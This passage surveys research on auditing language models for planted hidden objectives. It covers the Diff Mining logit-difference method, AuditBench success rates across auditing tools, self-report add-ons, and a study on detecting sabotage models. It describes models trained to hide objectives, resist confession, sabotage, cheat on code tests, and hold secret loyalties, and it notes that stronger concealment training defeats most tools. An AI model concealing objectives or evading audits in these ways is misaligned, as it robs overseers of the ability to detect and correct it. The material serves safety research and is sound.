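Researchers can also plant an objective in a model and test whether auditors find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model they had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One was that reward models favour chocolate in recipes, even where it is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide its objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

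In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic method on a public replication of that model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. The method runs the fine-tuned model and its base model on the same unrelated web text. At each position, it subtracts the base model's logit for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's, and records the tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often it recorded them. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and recording the top 100 tokens at each one.

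Within any one context, a difference in logits equals the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a constant, so the method ranks tokens in the same order as an implicit reward would. Counting across thousands of contexts helps remove meaningless tokens that rise only occasionally.

The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked near the top, along with several forms of "AI", the subject all the beliefs share. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method also found words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish responses. The method needs only the logits of both models, which must share a tokenizer.

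However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to beliefs on a list that an auditor wouldn't have. "Kotlin" reveals a topic, but not that the model believes reward models penalise nullable types in Kotlin code. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for the belief that reward models favour reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The tokens are better treated as leads for further questioning than as 17 or more recovered beliefs.

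*AuditBench* tests whether an auditor can identify a behaviour planted in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour.

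| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access to the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model to write prompts | Prompts without chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's turn, with a second model | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of a reply, with a second model | Control of the reply's opening | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

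Tools that use internal activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one of 16 runs to eight, but two of the prompting tools reached 15. None of the tools compared a model with its base, so these results can't show how the method in *Diff Mining* would have performed.

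The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Agents also failed to use good evidence. For example, in a model that cheated on tests of its code, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions.

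Some failures may come from the models instead. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the larger models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did, so the problem may be limited to the smaller ones.

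Access to the training data can help an auditor a great deal. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use a model and its fine-tuning data to train a small add-on that makes the model describe its own hidden behaviour. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they planted, including in a model that had become broadly misaligned in a way the data alone didn't predict. An earlier version of the approach missed some behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. The new add-on roughly halved the rate of these false reports but didn't eliminate them.

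How well an audit can recover a policy's objective also depends on whether the policy conceals it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

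Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their planted objectives are narrow and deliberately instilled, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge more diffusely. Each can also be described in one sentence, so an auditor's guess is easy to mark. An RLHF reward learned from thousands of comparisons consists of many small preferences that trade off against one another, and one sentence cannot describe it. "It flatters users" would count as a success in *AuditBench*, but to predict which egg answer a policy will write, an auditor needs to know how much flattery counts relative to brevity.
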